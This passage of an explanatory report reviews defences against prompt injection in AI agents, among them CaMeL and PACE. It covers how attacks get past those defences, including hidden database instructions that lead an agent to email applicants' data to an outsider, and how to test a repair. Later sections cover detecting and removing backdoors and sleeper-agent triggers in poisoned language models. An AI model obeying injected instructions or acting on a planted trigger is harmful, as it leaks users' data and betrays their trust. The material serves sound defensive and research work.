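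Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as paying bills and handling email. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the kinds of injection it was built to stop succeeded.

### Where CaMeL falls short

Many real tasks can't be planned in advance. An assistant that is buying something may find halfway through that it needs a login code from an email. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks of this kind. CaMeL let no attacks through but completed none of the tasks. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan, so the 77% mostly measures work that suits CaMeL.

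One way around this is to write a plan with many branches. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues did this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and the agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But an attacker could still influence which branch the agent took. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could lead the agent to the attacker's website.

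CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second summarised the results and a third sent the summary to a colleague. Each agent used CaMeL, without extra security policies. The third agent treated the summary as its user's request, so an instruction hidden in the database reached its planning model, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Passing untrusted values through a separate channel prevented this. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel.

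CaMeL was also not designed to stop misleading text. If a supplier's email makes Maria's assistant describe his invoice as already approved, the assistant hasn't taken any forbidden action, so the interpreter has nothing to block.

Other developers who adapt the idea may also fail to reproduce its protection. *INFUSE* (2026) applied a CaMeL-style control to an agent's shell commands and found that it barely changed the attack success rate. The control wasn't the full CaMeL system, but a company that says its product "uses the CaMeL approach" should show its own results.

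### PACE checks each action as it happens

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the best results among 2026 designs. PACE lets the assistant revise its plan, but checks every tool call just before it runs. The software first works out from the user's request what the assistant is allowed to do. When the model proposes a call, the software freezes the call's details, looks up where each value came from and lists the effects the call would have. One check compares those effects with the user's request. Another looks for ways that protected or untrusted data could lead to an unsafe effect.

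The table shows PACE's results with GPT-5.6 Luna under the most successful group of attacks in each case. Utility is the benchmark's score for useful work.

| Benchmark | Defence | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 100% | 74% |
| AgentDojo | CaMeL | 36% | 57% |
| AgentDojo | PACE | 8% | 72% |
| AgentDyn | None | 20% | 75% |
| AgentDyn | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| AgentDyn | PACE | 0% | 74% |

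CaMeL's 36% is much higher than the zero in its earlier results. The tests used different models and may have used different attacks and security policies, so a company can't use either figure to predict how its own version will perform.

Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It reduced utility by at most about three points on the full benchmarks, but on a smaller selection of AgentDyn tasks with another model, utility fell from 67% to 33%. The researchers also searched for attacks that would get past PACE in 30 cases. None succeeded, compared with 21 against the undefended assistant, but with so few cases the true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%.

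The full security guarantee applies only to a stricter version than the one that produced these scores. The stricter version always keeps dangerous data separate from unsafe effects. The tested version can allow a call that one check blocked if the other check approves it. That probably helps it complete more tasks, but a company can't claim the stricter version's guarantee and the tested version's utility for the same product.

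### Testing a repair

A retest should begin with the original attack, run on both the old and the repaired system. If the attack fails on the old system too, the test can't show whether the repair worked. *aiAuthZ* ran into this problem on AgentDojo, where both models resisted every attack in the test even with no defence in place. *APPA* (2026) left AgentDojo out for the same reason. But in the PACE results, one group of attacks on AgentDojo always worked against an undefended model, so resistance to one set of attacks is weak evidence of resistance to another.

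The next step is to vary the attack. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) shows a good way to do this for jailbreaks. For each original prompt, the researchers generate 19 harmful variants, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless prompts with similar structure or wording. A good repair makes the model refuse the original and its variants but still answer the harmless prompts. The researchers tested four methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs. Some made the model refuse many of the harmless prompts but hardly changed its score on a general knowledge test, so a company that checks only general ability could miss the damage.

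The same approach works for Maria's email. The tester can reword the instruction or move it to an attachment or calendar invitation. The harmless set should include emails with genuine instructions, such as a colleague asking for a file that Maria wants to send. In AgentDyn, two filters removed so much useful material along with the attacks that agents could complete very few tasks.

The tester also needs to be able to adapt the attack to the repair. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did this in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) with 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though the originally reported success rates were mostly near zero. *AutoDojo* (2026) found a smaller gap with a newer model. A filter stopped all of a fixed set of attacks, but newly generated ones succeeded 8.2%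 of the time, and the filter cut utility on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%.

Narisetty and colleagues point out that designs like CaMeL have also been tested mostly against fixed attacks. They tested one such system, Progent, which checks tool calls against a set of rules. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they tried only one handwritten attack on a small model, and their company builds its own tools on the same principle.

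The tester should count attempts before and after the repair. If an attack worked in eight of ten tries and now fails in all ten, the repair has clearly helped, but the remaining success rate could still be as high as 28%.

A fix that passes testing once may not keep working. *The Same Zero* (2026) describes a set of defences that stopped every attack in one test, where the model itself was refusing to obey, but let 1.9% of attacks through on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A model update could similarly change which attacks the model refuses, so the company should keep the original attack and its variants and rerun them on each new version. It should also test every app, since a check added to one may be missing from another.

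### Repairing a poisoned model

Deleting poisoned training data affects only models trained on the dataset afterward. If the shoe shop's bot learned a backdoor during fine-tuning, the shop can repair it fairly easily by removing the bad examples, discarding the fine-tuned copy and starting again from the provider's original model. If the poison entered during pretraining, the developer may have to repeat months of work.

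Removing most of the poisoned documents may not fix the flaw. If an attacker planted 500 and the developer removed half, the retrained model could still have the backdoor, since 250 were enough to create one in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Training the behaviour out of the existing model would be much cheaper, but this is unreliable. Microsoft notes that Anthropic tried a range of safety-training methods on backdoored models and failed to remove the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a newer method that was better at removing it without knowing the trigger, though only in the models tested.

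Blocking the known trigger doesn't fix the flaw. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off harmful answers. Finding the part of the model that recognises the trigger isn't enough either. In the small models that *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined, the internal features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the response, although removing certain other features could suppress the response.

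The best check after retraining is again to compare the model with a clean one, this time including near copies of the trigger. If the retrained model still misbehaves more often when the trigger is present, some of the poison probably remains. Without a clean model, any claim that the poison is completely gone is much weaker.

### Why a clean test doesn't rule out a backdoor

If nobody knows the trigger, ordinary testing is very unlikely to find it. Suppose the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible triggers, and a tester who tried a million every second would need more than 30 years to try them all. Partial triggers often work, which makes the search easier, but an attacker can also train the model to ignore them.

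Microsoft's scanner narrows the search to text that the model has memorised. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (about 88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six other models, whose backdoors made them write insecure code.

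A clean scan should therefore make a reviewer less suspicious, but not certain. If she thought there was a 50% chance that a model had a fixed-response backdoor, and the scanner misses 5 in 41, the chance after a clean scan is

(0.5 × 5/41) / (0.5 × 5/41 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 11%.

This assumes that the scanner never raises a false alarm, which a test on 13 clean models can't establish. The actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 23%. Even at a rate of 1%, if one model in 1,000 in a large public collection had a backdoor, more than 90% of the scanner's warnings would be about clean models.

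The scanner also depends on the model outputting its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested this idea on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. The experiment used plain sampling, not Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests a backdoor tied to a subject or a tone will be harder to find.

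Another approach is to watch for the bad behaviour as it begins. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes of a model's internal activity that almost perfectly separated normal behaviour from a backdoor about to act. The probes didn't need the trigger, but they may not work on other kinds of model or on a backdoor designed to evade them.

### What to do about flaws that nobody can fully remove

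Narisetty and colleagues say that OpenAI has described prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Companies disagree about what this means for individual reports. OpenAI's original bounty excluded model safety issues on similar grounds, but GitHub, Google and Anthropic paid for Guan's findings on coding agents, even though he thought the underlying weakness remained.

The companies that decline such reports have a reasonable argument when a report adds nothing new. If a company already knows that its model sometimes follows instructions in emails, a hundred more examples may not help much, and spending the money on an approval step might protect users better.

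However, a repair can be worth making even if it guarantees nothing. Suppose a malicious email reaches 1,000 people and hijacks 20% of their assistants. Training that reduces the rate to 2% would protect about 180 of those people, though the benefit will shrink if the attacker keeps trying. Such training may be the best repair available for some products, because stricter designs prevent too much useful work. On AgentDyn, a model trained to resist injections completed 53% of tasks under attack, while 9% of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL stopped every attack but was useless for those tasks.

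Prompt injection in general can therefore fairly be called unfixable, but that is a poor reason to reject a report of a particular harm. The company may not be able to guarantee that the model never follows instructions in a stranger's email, but it can stop the assistant from sending Maria's files without her approval.

The company should also keep separate records of the harm and the weakness that allowed it. Once the approval step passes its tests, the company can mark the theft of Maria's files as fixed. It should keep the record of the model's tendency to obey strangers' emails open, and list the attack's latest success rate and the number of attempts measured, because the same weakness could cause harm through a new tool.
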